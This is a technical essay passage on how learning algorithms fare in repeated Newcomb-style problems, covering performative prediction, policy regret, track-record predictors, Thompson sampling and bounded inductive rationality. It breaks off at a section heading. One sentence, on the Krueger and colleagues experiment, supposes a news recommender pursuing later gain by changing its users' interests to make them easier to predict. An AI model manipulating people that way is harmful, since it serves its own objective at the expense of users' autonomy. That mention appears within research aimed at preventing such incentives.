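Machine learning faces much the same difficulty outside Newcomb problems. A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges the applicant more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative when they change the outcomes they are about. The usual response is to retrain the model on the new data. But *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) explains that deploying the retrained model shifts the data again, so it may soon need retraining too.

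Perdomo and colleagues distinguish performatively stable models, which are the goal of retraining, from performatively optimal ones. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that arise while the stable model is deployed. A model is performatively optimal if no other model would do better when each is evaluated on the data that arise from its own deployment.

A biased coin illustrates the difference. A feature X is +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + θX, and the true probability is 1/2 + μX + εθX, where the last term is the forecast's influence on the coin. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), and the value with the smallest average squared error is μ/(1 − 2ε).

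With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining from θ = 0 gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and converges to 0.25. At that point, the model forecasts heads with probability 75% when X is +1, which is correct. The optimal θ is 1/3. It forecasts 83% when the true probability is 77%, but it also moves the coin's odds further from even, which makes the coin easier to predict. The average squared error falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833.

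In Newcomb's problem, the two goals lead to opposite policies. Suppose a learner has always one-boxed and now retrains on its data, treating the contents of the boxes as fixed. Every box was full, so two-boxing would have earned 15 instead of 10, and the learner switches to two-boxing. The next batch of boxes is empty, and two-boxing earns 5 instead of 0, so further retraining doesn't change the policy. Always two-boxing is therefore the stable, strongly ratifiable policy, even though always one-boxing is optimal.

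*Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a simple check for stability, which is to collect data under current conditions, find the best model for those data, and see whether the deployed model does as well. A learner in the two-boxing equilibrium would always pass this check. The review compares stable points to echo chambers, because what we hear in an echo chamber doesn't challenge our beliefs.

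Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the environment reacts only mildly and the loss is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards everywhere like a bowl. The reward in Newcomb's problem is linear in p when the boxes are held fixed, so the guarantee doesn't apply. A designer can add curvature with a regulariser, an extra term that penalises extreme policies, but this has a drawback in Newcomb's problem.

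Suppose the learner gets a bonus of λ times the entropy of its policy. Entropy measures how random the policy is, and is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and highest at p = 1/2. With this bonus, the stable policy has p = 1/(1 + exp(5/λ)), the same formula as for a softmax learner at temperature λ. The optimal policy has p = 1/(1 + exp(−5/λ)), which is one minus the stable value.

| Weight λ | Stable p | Average reward | Optimal p | Average reward |
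|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.269 | 6.34 | 0.731 | 8.66 |
| 2 | 0.076 | 5.38 | 0.924 | 9.62 |
| 1 | 0.007 | 5.03 | 0.993 | 9.97 |

The rewards in the table exclude the bonus. A larger λ brings the stable and optimal policies closer together, but only by pulling both towards one-boxing half the time.

### Following the slope of the policy value

A learner can also adjust its action probabilities directly, rather than search a fixed list of candidate policies. Policy-gradient methods do this in small steps, in the direction that seems to raise the reward. Bell and colleagues left these methods to future work, but the calculation for Newcomb's problem is short.

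The standard formula raises the probability of actions that earned more than the others. Its expected slope in p, the probability of one-boxing, is the difference between the two action values, 10p − (10p + 5) = −5, so it lowers p and ends in two-boxing. The true slope of the policy value is +5, because the predictor's response adds 10, which the standard formula leaves out. A method that adjusts policies can therefore still fail if its updates are based on comparing actions.

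The simplest fix is to run two nearby policies and compare their average rewards. At p = 0.2, the learner could run one block of rounds at 0.1 and another at 0.3. These average 5.5 and 6.5, a difference of 1 over a distance of 0.2, which gives the correct slope of 5. The estimate is noisy, however, and halving the distance between the policies also halves the difference in reward, so the learner needs about four times as many rounds to measure the slope with the same relative precision.

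*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) uses a two-point comparison of this kind for problems with many states. Mandal and colleagues introduced performative reinforcement learning in 2023 and showed that a stable policy can remain a fixed distance from the optimal one. According to Chen and Huang, all earlier methods aimed only at stable policies, by repeatedly solving an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the environment held fixed. Their algorithm instead estimates the true slope and moves part of the way towards the policy that this slope most favours. It keeps every action's probability above a minimum because the slope of the entropy bonus becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero.

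Their theorem guarantees that the algorithm gets close to the optimal policy in polynomial time. It assumes that the environment responds smoothly to the policy, that the learner visits every state often enough, and that the regulariser is strong relative to the environment's response. In their experiments, the algorithm found optimal policies more effectively than existing methods.

The regulariser has to be strong when the predictor runs the learner's program three times and goes with the majority. The policy value then falls from 5 at p = 0 to about 4.8 at p = 0.09, before climbing to about 10.2 at p = 0.91. Without a bonus, a learner that starts below 0.09 and follows the true slope still ends up always two-boxing. An entropy bonus with λ at about 5.8 removes the valley, so the learner climbs to the single remaining peak from any starting point. But the bonus also moves that peak to about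 p = 0.75, where the average reward is about 9.7. The learner with five candidates does slightly better without any bonus, because it tries p = 1 directly and gets 10.

### The cost of a large policy space

The list of candidate policies stays short only when a single number describes each policy. A learner with two actions in each of 10 states must choose a separate probability for each state. With five possible values for each probability, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly 10 million, and trying each for one block of 100 rounds would take almost a billion rounds. With 20 states, there are about 95 trillion combinations. A learner with action values needs only 20 estimates for 10 states, which is a good reason to use action values wherever the environment doesn't respond to the policy.

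A long list also makes the learner more likely to pick a candidate that was merely lucky. Suppose a thousand candidates all have a true value of 7.5, and the learner tries each for one block, with block averages having a standard deviation of 0.56. The highest recorded average will typically be around 9.3. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* guards against a similar error by adding policies slowly enough for the estimates to keep up. In *Predictable Exploration*, Demski suggests searching only policies that depend on a few key beliefs, but he doesn't say how to choose those beliefs.

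In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) calculate how performative regret grows during such a search. This regret is the total shortfall against the best fixed model, with each model judged on the data it produces when deployed. For methods that settle on a stable point, it generally grows in proportion to the number of deployments, as in the two-boxing equilibrium. In each phase, the paper's own algorithm deploys a spread of models long enough to measure each to a given precision, discards those that can't be optimal, and halves the margin of error for the next phase.

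Apart from logarithmic factors and a smaller term, the regret after T deployments grows no faster than T to the power (d + 1)/(d + 2). The number d, called the zooming dimension, reflects how many models are nearly optimal, and at worst it equals the number of parameters. The average loss per deployment shrinks as T to the power −1/(d + 2). Reducing it to a tenth takes 1,000 times as many deployments if d is 1, and a trillion times as many if d is 10. Newcomb's problem is an easy case with d = 0, because all the nearly optimal policies lie in a short interval next to p = 1.

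The algorithm needs fewer deployments because it uses more than the average reward. It uses the data that each model produced and can compute how any other model would have scored on the same data. It is also given a limit on how much the data can change from one model to another. In Newcomb's problem, the learner would be given the payoffs and could infer from its reward whether the box was full. It would also be given that raising p by some amount raises the chance of a full box by at most that amount.

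Ignoring sampling error, such a learner can find the best policy in two trials. It first tries p = 0 and finds every box empty. From this it can infer that under any other policy p, the chance of a full box is at most p, so the policy value is at most 5 + 5p. It then tries p = 1 and gets 10, which no lower p can match. If it knew only that the policy value changes by at most 15 per unit of p, the same two trials would rule out only the policies with p below a third.

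The bound also improves as the environment reacts less to the model. If it doesn't react at all, the term that grows with d disappears and the regret grows roughly as the square root of T. One deployment then provides data for judging every model.

Bell and colleagues mention another way to learn from few trials, which is to train a program to predict the average reward from a description of the whole policy. The program could then estimate the value of policies the learner has never tried. They note that this avoids, in principle, the failures of learners that rely on action values, but that they don't yet know whether it is practical.

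They also expect that most real environments depend only partly on the policy. Most of what a self-driving car encounters depends only on its actions, and other drivers' opinion of its habits affects only some situations. If a designer knew that a predictor watched just one of the 10 states in the example above, the learner could explore five policies for that state and use ordinary action values in the other nine. It would have to let the action values settle under each of the five before scoring the whole policy, since the best behaviour in the other states may depend on what the predictor expects.

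## Predictors that learn from the track record

A policy predictor responds as soon as the learner changes its probability of one-boxing. A track-record predictor uses only past choices, so the learner has to build up a record before the predictions change. In the simplest version, the predictor fills the opaque box only if the learner's last k choices were all one-boxing. One-boxing then gives up 5 now but helps get later boxes filled.

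### Waiting for a run

Suppose k is 10 and a habitual two-boxer one-boxes in a random tenth of rounds. The box stays empty until ten exploratory rounds happen to come in a row. If each round is exploratory with probability ε, the expected wait for a run of k is

(1 − εᵏ) / ((1 − ε)εᵏ)

This comes to about 11 billion rounds, or 350 years at one round per second. A learner that one-boxes on purpose needs only ten rounds and gives up a total reward of 50.

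| Record required, k | Expected wait when exploring at a rate of 0.1 | Length of a deliberate run | Reward forgone in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 rounds | 1 round | 5 |
| 3 | 1,110 rounds | 3 rounds | 15 |
| 5 | 111,110 rounds | 5 rounds | 25 |
| 10 | 11 billion rounds | 10 rounds | 50 |

Even when a random run of ten occurs, the learner will probably draw the wrong conclusion from it. With probability 0.9 it two-boxes in the next round, finds the box full and earns 15, which raises its estimate for two-boxing. To earn 10 by one-boxing, it needs eleven exploratory rounds in a row, which take 111 billion rounds on average.

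More exploration shortens the wait for a run of ten one-boxing rounds. A learner that chooses by coin toss completes such a run after 2,046 rounds on average. But frequent exploration also interrupts the runs of a learner that already one-boxes by habit, which is the better policy. If it two-boxes in a random tenth of rounds, its last ten rounds are all one-boxing only 35% of the time, and its payoff averages 3.99 per round. A habitual two-boxer with the same exploration rate averages 4.5. Even a learner that scores whole policies would wrongly rank two-boxing above one-boxing if it kept mixing random single actions into both.

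Keeping a separate estimate for each length of the current run doesn't shorten the wait for the first full box either, unless high starting estimates lead the learner to continue the run. Until it first reaches a full box, two-boxing has always earned it 5 and one-boxing nothing.

### Patient enough to stay but not to begin

A learner that knows the rule can plan the run, but whether the run is worthwhile depends on how heavily it weights later rounds. Let γ be its discount factor, so that a reward n rounds away counts γⁿ times as much as a reward now.

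Suppose first that the box is already full. One-boxing forever is worth 10/(1 − γ). Two-boxing forever brings 15 once and 5 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 5γ/(1 − γ). One-boxing is better if

10 > 15(1 − γ) + 5γ

that is, if γ is above 1/2. (Two-boxing once and then rebuilding the record is never better than both of these plans.)

Suppose the learner has just two-boxed. It must one-box k times, earning nothing, before it earns its first 10, so one-boxing forever is worth 10γᵏ/(1 − γ). Two-boxing forever is worth 5/(1 − γ), so switching to one-boxing is better only if γᵏ is above 1/2.

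| Record required, k | Discount factor needed to continue | Discount factor needed to begin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.794 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.933 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.993 |

With k = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, a learner that knows everything about the predictor should keep one-boxing if it starts with a full box and keep two-boxing if it starts with an empty one. The two cases differ only in the learner's history.

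At a discount factor of 0.9, finishing the run is worth six more unpaid rounds of one-boxing (0.9⁶ is 0.53) but not seven (0.9⁷ is 0.48). Four accidental one-boxings in a row would therefore be enough to make this learner finish the run, but at an exploration rate of 0.1 they would take about 11,000 rounds to occur.

A larger prize also makes patience less important. With M in the opaque box and K in the transparent one, K/M replaces 1/2 in both conditions. For Nozick's dollar amounts and k = 10, a discount factor of about 0.501 is enough to begin.

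### External regret and policy regret

Researchers usually judge a learner in a repeated game by its regret, the reward it missed compared with some benchmark. External regret is the shortfall against the best fixed action, with the contents of every box kept as they were. Policy regret is the shortfall against the best fixed policy, taking into account how the predictor would have reacted to it. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) introduced policy regret in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* because external regret loses much of its meaning when the environment reacts to the learner. The benchmark for external regret is a player who takes different actions while the environment keeps responding to the original ones.

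The two measures give opposite verdicts on the two habits. The table is for 1,000 rounds with k = 10, starting without a record.

| Habit | Reward earned | Best fixed action, boxes held as they were | External regret | Best fixed policy, predictor reacting | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always two-boxing | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 | 9,900 | 4,900 |
| Always one-boxing | 9,900 | 14,900 | 5,000 | 9,900 | 0 |

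Over T rounds, always two-boxing has no external regret but a policy regret of 5T − 10k, which grows linearly. Always one-boxing has no policy regret but an external regret of 5T.

No mix of one-boxing and two-boxing keeps both external regret and policy regret low. Suppose a learner one-boxes in N of the T rounds. With the boxes held fixed, it earns exactly 5 less in each of those rounds than two-boxing would, so its external regret is 5N. Keeping external regret low in this game therefore means learning to two-box. Every full box comes just after a one-boxing round, so the box is full at most N times and the learner earns at most 5T + 5N. Always one-boxing would have earned 10(T − k). The policy regret is therefore at least 5T − 5N − 10k, and the two regrets add up to at least 5T − 10k.

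Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can achieve low regret in the usual sense by "learning how to make its competitors look bad". Two-boxing does this because it leads the predictor to leave the opaque box empty in later rounds, where one-boxing would then earn nothing.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general conflict theorem. Against some opponents with a short memory, any player with sublinear external regret (regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds) has linear policy regret, and vice versa. In the main text's example, a player whose last two actions were the same gets 1/2 for repeating that action and 1 for switching, while a player whose last two actions differed gets 0. The example as described there has a loophole, because a player who switches action every second round alternates between 1 and 0, averages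 as much as a constant player, and also has no external regret. The inequality above rules out this loophole in the box game.

The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use stable learning algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing a few of one player's recent actions hardly changes what the other player does next. A predictor that empties the box for ten rounds after one lapse is far from stable.

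### What blocks can guarantee

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every opponent with unlimited memory. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove this with an opponent that bases every later loss on the learner's first action. The learner chooses some action in round 1 with positive probability p. From round 2 on, the opponent imposes a loss of 1 per round if the learner started with that action, and no loss otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T rounds is about pT, whereas always taking a different action would incur no loss. With two actions, one of them has a p of at least 1/2. The learner's external regret is zero, because its actions after round 1 don't affect its losses.

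This opponent is harmful because no amount of later one-boxing makes up for earlier two-boxing. A long memory alone need not be harmful. Consider a predictor that fills the box with a probability equal to the share of one-boxing in the learner's entire record. If a learner two-boxes for 1,000 rounds and then one-boxes for a million, the early rounds become a shrinking share of the record, and empty boxes reduce its total reward over that million by about 69,000, or 0.07 per round.

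For opponents with a limited memory, Arora and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed by holding each action for a block of rounds. An ordinary bandit algorithm chooses an action, repeats it for τ rounds, and then receives the block's average as if it were the reward of a single round. If the opponent remembers m past actions, τ is larger than m, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy regret is at most

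τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

R(J) is the algorithm's external regret over J rounds. The first term is that regret, multiplied by τ because each choice now lasts τ rounds. The second term allows for up to m rounds at the start of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous block, and the third covers an unfinished block at the end. For a standard algorithm, R grows as the square root of J. If each block lasts about T^(1/3) rounds, the total grows as T^(2/3), so the loss per round goes to zero.

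With blocks, an algorithm built to reduce external regret learns to one-box, because the track-record predictor now resembles an action predictor. Most of the predictor's reaction to an action falls within the block in which the learner scores that action, so the learner compares the actions correctly. With k = 10 and blocks of 100 rounds, a one-boxing block averages 9 after a two-boxing block and 10 after another one-boxing block. A two-boxing block averages 5.1 after a one-boxing block and 5 after another two-boxing block.

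This works only if the blocks are long enough. In a block of 15 rounds, one-boxing after two-boxing averages only 3.3, so it looks worse than two-boxing. It reliably looks better only in blocks of more than 22 rounds. A learner that knows k can instead leave the first k rounds of each block out of the score, as Arora and colleagues suggest. One-boxing then scores exactly 10 and two-boxing exactly 5.

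The general guarantee is weak for runs of realistic length. For the algorithm EXP3 with two actions, k = 10 and rewards up to 15, the bound's leading term stays above the loss from always two-boxing until about 350,000 rounds. After a billion rounds it still allows a loss of 0.35 per round. But the guarantee has to cover opponents that change their rule from round to round, and the learner could do much better against a simple predictor.

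### Later improvements

In 2012 it was unclear whether T^(2/3) was the best possible rate. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) showed that it is, apart from logarithmic factors. In its setting, the learner incurs an extra loss whenever it changes action, which is a simple case of an environment where losses depend on the previous action as well as the current one. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, showed that for a fixed number of actions the best achievable regret grows as T^(2/3)/(log T)^(2/3), so plain blocks are slightly suboptimal.

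Gan's algorithm changes action at random moments inside each block and gives the most weight to rewards just before and after a change. Against a track-record predictor, these rewards would favour the wrong action, because the box is still empty just after a switch to one-boxing and still full just after a switch to two-boxing. Gan's proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that rewards, apart from the fee, don't depend on past actions.

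A bigger gain is possible if the predictor's rule never changes. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (Malik, Li and Singh, 2022) studies rewards that depend on how many times the learner took the same action in the last m rounds, including the current one. The box game fits this description with m = k + 1. One-boxing pays 10 if its tally is k + 1 and nothing otherwise. Two-boxing pays 15 if its tally is 1 and 5 otherwise.

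If rewards are noiseless, the learner can measure the payoff at every tally once and then plan the best sequence. For k = 10 and rewards up to 15, Malik and colleagues' bound limits total regret to 360, however long the game lasts. With noisy rewards, their algorithm's regret grows roughly as the square root of T. Their benchmark is also stricter, since it allows any sequence of actions. This makes little difference in the box game, because the best sequence is to one-box until the last round and then take both boxes, which earns only 5 more than one-boxing throughout.

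The algorithm needs to know m, or at least an upper bound on it, and with noisy rewards it takes an impractical amount of computation. It also relies on the rewards depending on the tally. Malik and colleagues show that if the rewards depend instead on a secret pattern of recent actions, any learner may need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with m. If a predictor filled the box only after one particular sequence of ten choices, the learner would have 1,024 possible sequences to try. A learner that holds one action per block would never find a mixed sequence, but it would still have no policy regret against fixed actions, since no fixed action would fill the box either.

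Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study games with many states. Their opponent reacts to the learner's recent policies, including the current one, so it combines features of a policy predictor and a track-record predictor. Limiting the opponent to a short memory and a fixed rule is no longer enough to ensure low regret, because the learner may have to try exponentially many policies. If the opponent also responds similarly to similar policies, regret can grow as slowly as the square root of T.

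Arora (2026), in *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, obtains the same rate when the learner sees only part of the state, and proves that no algorithm can improve on it as T grows. The result extends to opponents whose memory fades gradually. The algorithm keeps the same policy throughout each epoch and raises the maximum epoch length over time. It ends an epoch early only if the data refute the model that made the policy look good. The paper shows that the guarantee fails without this test.

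*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead allows unlimited memory but limits how strongly the environment reacts. The total effect of the learner's history on its rewards may grow only as the square root of T. This condition excludes Newcomb's problem, where the predictor's reaction is worth 10 in every round.

### Following one hypothesis for a whole horizon

Thompson sampling is another way to get a deliberate run, besides blocks. The learner assigns probabilities to several models of its environment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and does what would be best if that model were true. In the version relevant here, it keeps acting on that model for a whole effective horizon before it draws again. The effective horizon is the number of rounds that contains all but a small fraction of the learner's discounted future.

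Suppose a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 gives a probability of 0.1 to the model "ten one-boxings in a row fill the box" and 0.9 to "the box is always empty". Its horizon, which covers all but the last 5% of the discounted future, is 59 rounds. When it draws the first model, it one-boxes for the whole horizon and finds a full box in the eleventh round. It draws that model about once every ten horizons, or 590 rounds. If it drew a new model every round, it would one-box with an independent probability of 0.1 each time, and the expected wait for a run of ten would again be 11 billion rounds. Two-boxing gives no evidence about which model is right, because both predict an empty box.

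The horizon is also long enough that its end never makes the learner abandon a worthwhile run partway through. A run is worth starting only if γᵏ is above 1/2, and any horizon that leaves out less than half of the discounted future is then longer than k rounds.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) applies Thompson sampling to agents that don't know what game they are in or who else is playing. If all of them sample from a very broad class of models, they approach a Nash equilibrium, in the sense that the probability that each is playing nearly a best response to the others approaches 1.

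This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a best response is only the best continuation from the history that has actually occurred. With k = 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, two-boxing is a best response for a learner with an empty box, and one-boxing is a best response for a learner with a full one, so either habit satisfies the theorem. The theorem is also consistent with the impossibility result for unforgiving opponents, since a learner that has lost its chance of a good outcome can still play a best response from then on while its policy regret keeps growing.

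An equilibrium may also be bad for everyone in it. Leike and colleagues give the example of two Bayesian agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which weigh all the policies they consider possible instead of sampling one. Each considers only policies that cooperate until a chosen round or until the other agent defects, then defect forever. The agents end up cooperating permanently or defecting permanently, and both outcomes are equilibria. Leike and colleagues also note that learners generally don't discover what would have happened on paths they never took.

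### Short-sighted learners that one-box anyway

An early experiment with the k = 1 game had the opposite aim. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, wanted learners that ignore the future, because such learners have no reason to change their environment for later gain. A news recommender that pursued later gain, for instance, could change its users' interests to make them easier to predict. In the experiment, an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous action.

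| Current action | Previous action: cooperate | Previous action: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0 | −1 |
| Defect | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Adding 1 to each reward and then multiplying the result by 10 gives 10, 0, 15 and 5. Cooperating is one-boxing, and a short-sighted learner passes the test by two-boxing.

Krueger and colleagues ran 30 Q-learners with a discount factor of zero, an exploration rate of 0.1 and plain averages as value estimates. Ten of them failed by cooperating most of the time, and longer runs of 50,000 rounds showed the same pattern. The learners had started with the previous action set to cooperation and one invented memory of defecting for a poor reward. Without a start of this kind, they always came to defect.

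In the cooperating runs, both estimates stayed near −0.07, or 9.3 on the scale of the boxes. A learner that keeps cycling back to one-boxing would produce such estimates. If its two averages stay equal, both are 10 − 5x, where x is the share of rounds in which it two-boxes. An average of 9.3 therefore corresponds to two-boxing in 14% of rounds, which agrees with the plotted runs, where the learner cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds. The calculation also implies that two-boxing comes in bursts of a little over two rounds, in which the first round pays 15 and the next pays 5.

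These learners were still short-sighted. Their averages for one-boxing came mostly from rounds that followed one-boxing, so they partly reflected the value of the habit. Krueger and colleagues had no proof that the behaviour would last forever. It also isn't a dependable route to one-boxing, since it happened in only 10 of 30 runs after a favourable start.

Selection among whole learners was more effective. In population-based training, several learners run in parallel, and copies of the most successful replace the least successful. Short-sighted learners that nearly always defected on their own often came to cooperate in large populations with frequent selection. A learner that has just earned a good reward probably cooperated in the round before, so selection favours cooperation even when it is based on only a single round's reward.

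To prevent this, the experimenters moved each learner to a different copy of the environment after every round, so that one learner's one-boxing filled the box for the next learner. Cooperation fell to nearly the baseline level, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Once rotated, no Q-learner cooperated in more than half of its rounds. A designer who wants one-boxing should instead have each learner face boxes filled according to its own record.

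### Is this still Newcomb's problem?

One objection to the whole approach is that repetition replaces Newcomb's problem with an ordinary repeated game. Neal and Schmidt-Petri both make versions of this objection. They are right about the causes when the predictor learns from the track record, because one-boxing in one round leads the predictor to fill the box in later rounds.

The game differs from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two rational players. If both players know which round is the last, both defect in it. Neither then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. It doesn't apply to a predictor that reads the record, because the predictor has no interests and doesn't anticipate anything. The learner should take both boxes in the last round, but two-boxing in the round before would gain 5 and then lose 10 in the last.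 Once the record is in place, one-boxing is best in every round except the last, provided there is little or no discounting.

Abram Demski points out in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* that cooperation unravels again if the predictor can foresee when the game will end. A predictor that expects two-boxing in the final round leaves the opaque box empty in that round, whatever the learner did before. The learner then has no later reward to protect by one-boxing in the previous round, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. A learner that predictably one-boxes would do better in all of these rounds.

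However, the objection doesn't explain why a learner fails at the game. With k = 10, a two-boxing learner that explores single actions fails because it almost never tries one-boxing ten times in a row. It would fail in the same way if a simple machine that predicted nothing filled the box after ten presses of a button.

### Is a steep discounter right to two-box?

In the same comments, Demski asked Vanessa Kosoy about an agent whose encounters with the predictor are so far apart that it values 5 now more than 10 at the next encounter. Kosoy accepted that this agent should two-box, since it cares more about the immediate gain than the later loss. Demski thought this was a failure rather than a matter of preference, because at each encounter the agent would rather have been a predictable one-boxer. He compared it to the inconsistency of people who keep abandoning their own plans.

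With k = 1 and a discount factor of 0.4, an agent facing a full box gains 5 by two-boxing and loses 10 in the next round, which discounting reduces to 4. In the next round the box is empty, and the agent would be better off with the extra 10. But two-boxing still gains 5 now for a discounted loss of 4, so it two-boxes again.

This agent regrets its past, but its plans are consistent. In round 1 it intends to two-box in round 2, and it does. It would refuse a round-1 offer to bind it to one-boxing in round 2, because by its own discounting it would lose 2 and gain only 1.6 in round 3. The offer becomes attractive only if the predictor can see the commitment and fills the round-2 box because of it, since the agent then gains 4 and gives up 2. Kosoy agreed that the agent would accept such a visible commitment.

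In Demski's stronger case, both sides have time to think before the first round, and the predictor has the agent's source code. The predictor is then likely to be right from the start, so an agent of the one-boxing type earns more in round 1. Discounting can't justify two-boxing in this case, because the gain from one-boxing isn't delayed. Kosoy doubted that the case makes sense if the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, because the agent could work out the forecast and do the opposite. She also asked how the agent would know that the first forecast is reliable. If it learned this from meeting many predictors, it would also learn that one-boxing earns more.

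Demski and Kosoy disagreed less than it first appears. Demski accepted that a steep discounter should two-box if the predictor's first forecast is fixed or random and only later forecasts depend on the record. That settles the matter for a pure track-record predictor. The dispute remains for a predictor that can also follow the agent's reasoning. In that case, the agent needs a way to discover that deciding early and visibly is worthwhile, and Demski suggested that it could practise on smaller problems of the same kind first. Kosoy's more practical objection to steep discounting was that an agent that starts out ignorant has no time to learn unless it cares about the future. At a discount factor of 0.4, a reward ten rounds away counts for about a ten-thousandth of its size, so no ten-round trial could be worthwhile for this agent.

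## Learners that test hypotheses about what pays

For the learners described so far, exploration is a setting that the designer can get wrong. Two theories instead make it part of the definition of a good learner. Under the first, a learner must keep testing any hypothesis that keeps predicting more reward than the learner expects to get. Under the second, a learner must get at least the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees, which usually requires exploration.

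### Promises and tests

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) set out the first theory in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. They wanted a standard of rationality for agents that can't work out every consequence of what they know, and whose environment may contain a prediction of their choice. Their "boundedly rational inductive agent" faces an endless series of decision problems. In each one, it chooses from a finite list of options, states how much reward it expects, and then receives the reward. The theory doesn't define what reward the other options would have given.

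A hypothesis is a rule that gives an option to choose in each round and a reward to expect from it, such as "one-box and expect 10." The agent considers a large class of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within a certain time, and must meet two conditions.

The first is no overestimation. In the long run, the agent's average estimate must not exceed its average reward.

The second requirement is coverage. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round in which the hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate. A test of the hypothesis is a round in which the agent takes the option it recommends, and the test set is the set of tests that the agent counts. The hypothesis's record is the sum of reward minus promise over the test set. The agent may reject a hypothesis infinitely often only if this record falls without limit.

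An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, but it rejects hypotheses whose recommendations would earn the promised reward, while an agent that always estimates the maximum rejects no hypotheses but overestimates. The greedy learner that two-boxes forever fails the coverage requirement because it rejects "one-box and expect 10" in every round and never tests it.

The promises matter as well as the tests, because an action's average reward depends on the rounds in which the learner tries it. Suppose that all the amounts are ten times larger in half of the rounds, and that a learner tries one-boxing only in the small rounds and two-boxing only in the large ones. With a perfect action predictor, one-boxing averages 10 and two-boxing averages 50, so a learner that follows the law of effect prefers two-boxing. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that any deterministic way of scheduling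 tests is biased like this for some series of problems. If a hypothesis promises 10 for one-boxing in small rounds and 100 in large ones, its promise is accurate whichever rounds the agent picks.

### An auction among hypotheses

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues construct one. In each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to decide:

1. Each hypothesis has some wealth, initially 0. It bids its promise or its entire wealth, whichever is smaller.
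2. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends, and uses the winning bid as its estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the round's reward.
4. Every hypothesis gets an allowance. In round n, hypothesis number i gets 1/(n i²).

The allowance is for rewards between 0 and 1, but the boxes pay up to 15, so here it becomes 15/(n i²). Suppose the predictor is a perfect action predictor and there are three hypotheses, in this order: "two-box and expect 5", "one-box and expect 10" and "two-box and expect 15". The first hypothesis wins the tie in round 1.

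| Round | Bid of "two-box, 5" | Bid of "one-box, 10" | Bid of "two-box, 15" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 3.75 | 1.67 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 5.63 | 2.50 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | 3.06 | 10 |
| 228 | 5 | 10 | 10.01 | 5 |

The agent one-boxes from round 3 onwards, except when the third hypothesis has saved enough to outbid the second. This happens in rounds 228 and 4,570, and then around rounds 92,000 and 1.8 million. Each of these tests costs the hypothesis about 5, and the number of rounds must increase twentyfold before it has saved another 5. The tests become rare because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows slowly, but they never stop, because the sum grows without limit and so any hypothesis can eventually afford any bid.

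The shrinking allowance also limits overestimation. The agent's estimate in each round is the winning hypothesis's bid. No hypothesis that wins a round ever goes into debt, so the total paid in bids can't exceed the rewards plus the allowances. The allowances for all possible hypotheses add up to at most about 355 over a million rounds, so the agent overestimates by at most about 0.0004 per round on average.

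These guarantees cover only the long run. A hypothesis far down the list gets a tiny allowance, so its first test may come very late. If "one-box and expect 10" were number 5 instead of number 2, and no other hypothesis outbid "two-box and expect 5", the agent would first one-box after about 2,300 rounds, or after about 170 trillion if it were number 10.

### From a kept promise to one-boxing

Theorem 3 of Oesterheld and colleagues concerns an option that always pays at least L when the agent takes it. If the agent can identify the option and compute L cheaply enough, its long-run average reward is at least L. (L may vary from round to round, in which case the average of L is the bound.) With a perfect action predictor, one-boxing follows in four steps:

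1. Whenever the agent one-boxes, the predictor has foreseen it, so the agent gets 10.
2. The hypothesis "one-box and expect 10" therefore has a record of exactly 0, whichever rounds the agent uses as tests.
3. A record of 0 doesn't fall without limit, so the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. From some round onwards, its estimate is at least 10.
4. The agent doesn't overestimate, so its average reward is at least 10 in the long run. Two-boxing pays only 5, so the share of rounds in which it two-boxes goes to zero.

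If the predictor is right only 90% of the time, one-boxing doesn't guarantee a reward in any single round, but a similar theorem covers random payoffs. The hypothesis "one-box and expect 8.99" builds up an ever larger positive record, as does any other one-boxing hypothesis with an estimate slightly below 9. The agent's average reward must therefore reach 9, provided the agent can't tell in advance when the predictor will be wrong.

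### Tests that the predictor doesn't foresee

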